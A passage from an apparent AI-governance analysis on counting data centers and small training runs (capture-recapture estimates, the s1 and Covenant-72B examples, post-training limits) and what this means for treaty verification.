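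Estimating each size group separately removes the bias in this example, but the result for small sites then depends on only four matches. With two matches instead of four, the estimate would double to 800. The method also cannot estimate the number of sites that neither list could include, so adding 10,000 undetectable containers to the example would not change any number in the last four columns.

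Lists are also compiled partly from other lists. Epoch AI finds some sites through news reports and other databases, and Xie and colleagues use commercial directories to find candidates. This increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. The estimate can instead be too high if the lists specialize in different kinds of site. If one covered mainly university clusters and the other mainly commercial campuses, few sites would match.

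An analyst could try the method on Epoch AI's 96 sites and the 181 that Xie and colleagues confirmed. If 70 sites appeared on both lists, the formula would give a total of 248 sites, and with 50 shared sites it would give 348. The analyst would first have to remove older sites from Xie and colleagues' list because Epoch AI mostly excludes them. The result would probably be a minimum because both projects find large sites more easily.

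### When small runs matter

Small sites usually affect a world total less than other uncertainties do. If sites below 10 MW hold 20% of capacity, an analyst who counts only larger sites can correct the total by multiplying it by 1.25. Uncertainty about the share of capacity used for training can alone change an estimate by a factor of 2.

Small sites matter much more for counting the places where training could happen than for estimating total compute. Pilz and Heim's midpoints imply that 96% of data centers are below 10 MW. A treaty that required inspectors to visit every site capable of a given training run could therefore cover thousands of sites, even if a few hundred held nearly all the compute.

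Capacity doesn't determine the number of runs, either. A million H100-equivalents working for 90 days could carry out one run of 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP or about 3,100 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The number can't be inferred from published models, because many can't be linked to particular hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of top models.

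Some small runs are important because they build on large ones. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers generated by a Google model. This was also a form of distillation, and it substantially improved the model's results on competition mathematics. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 10^19 FLOP at 40% utilization. Training the original Qwen model took roughly 350,000 times as much compute. Omitting the fine-tuning run would barely change an estimate of the world's total training compute, but it would leave one model out of a count of those with strong mathematical abilities.

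| Run | Approximate compute | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of s1-32B (2025) | 10^19 FLOP | less than 1 |
| Post-training of DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP | more than 100 |
| Decentralized training of Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | about 150 |

The DeepSeek figure assumes that pre-training took about as much compute as it did for V3. A treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no other proposal with a fixed limit for post-training. A container with 100 H100s needs a month to reach that limit, but it could need several months if reinforcement learning kept utilization low.

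According to its 2026 technical report, participants trained the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about eight times the compute for INTELLECT-1, a decentralized model from 2024, but only an eightieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Outsiders know about the decentralized projects because the organizers publicized them. Open projects therefore show what decentralized training can achieve, but not how many groups are doing it privately.

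Small sites also become more important as training methods improve. If the exponent is 0.7 and the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, the number of sites large enough to reach that capability grows about 3.5-fold a year, even if nobody builds new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute requirement falls, finding hidden sites will become impractical before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does.
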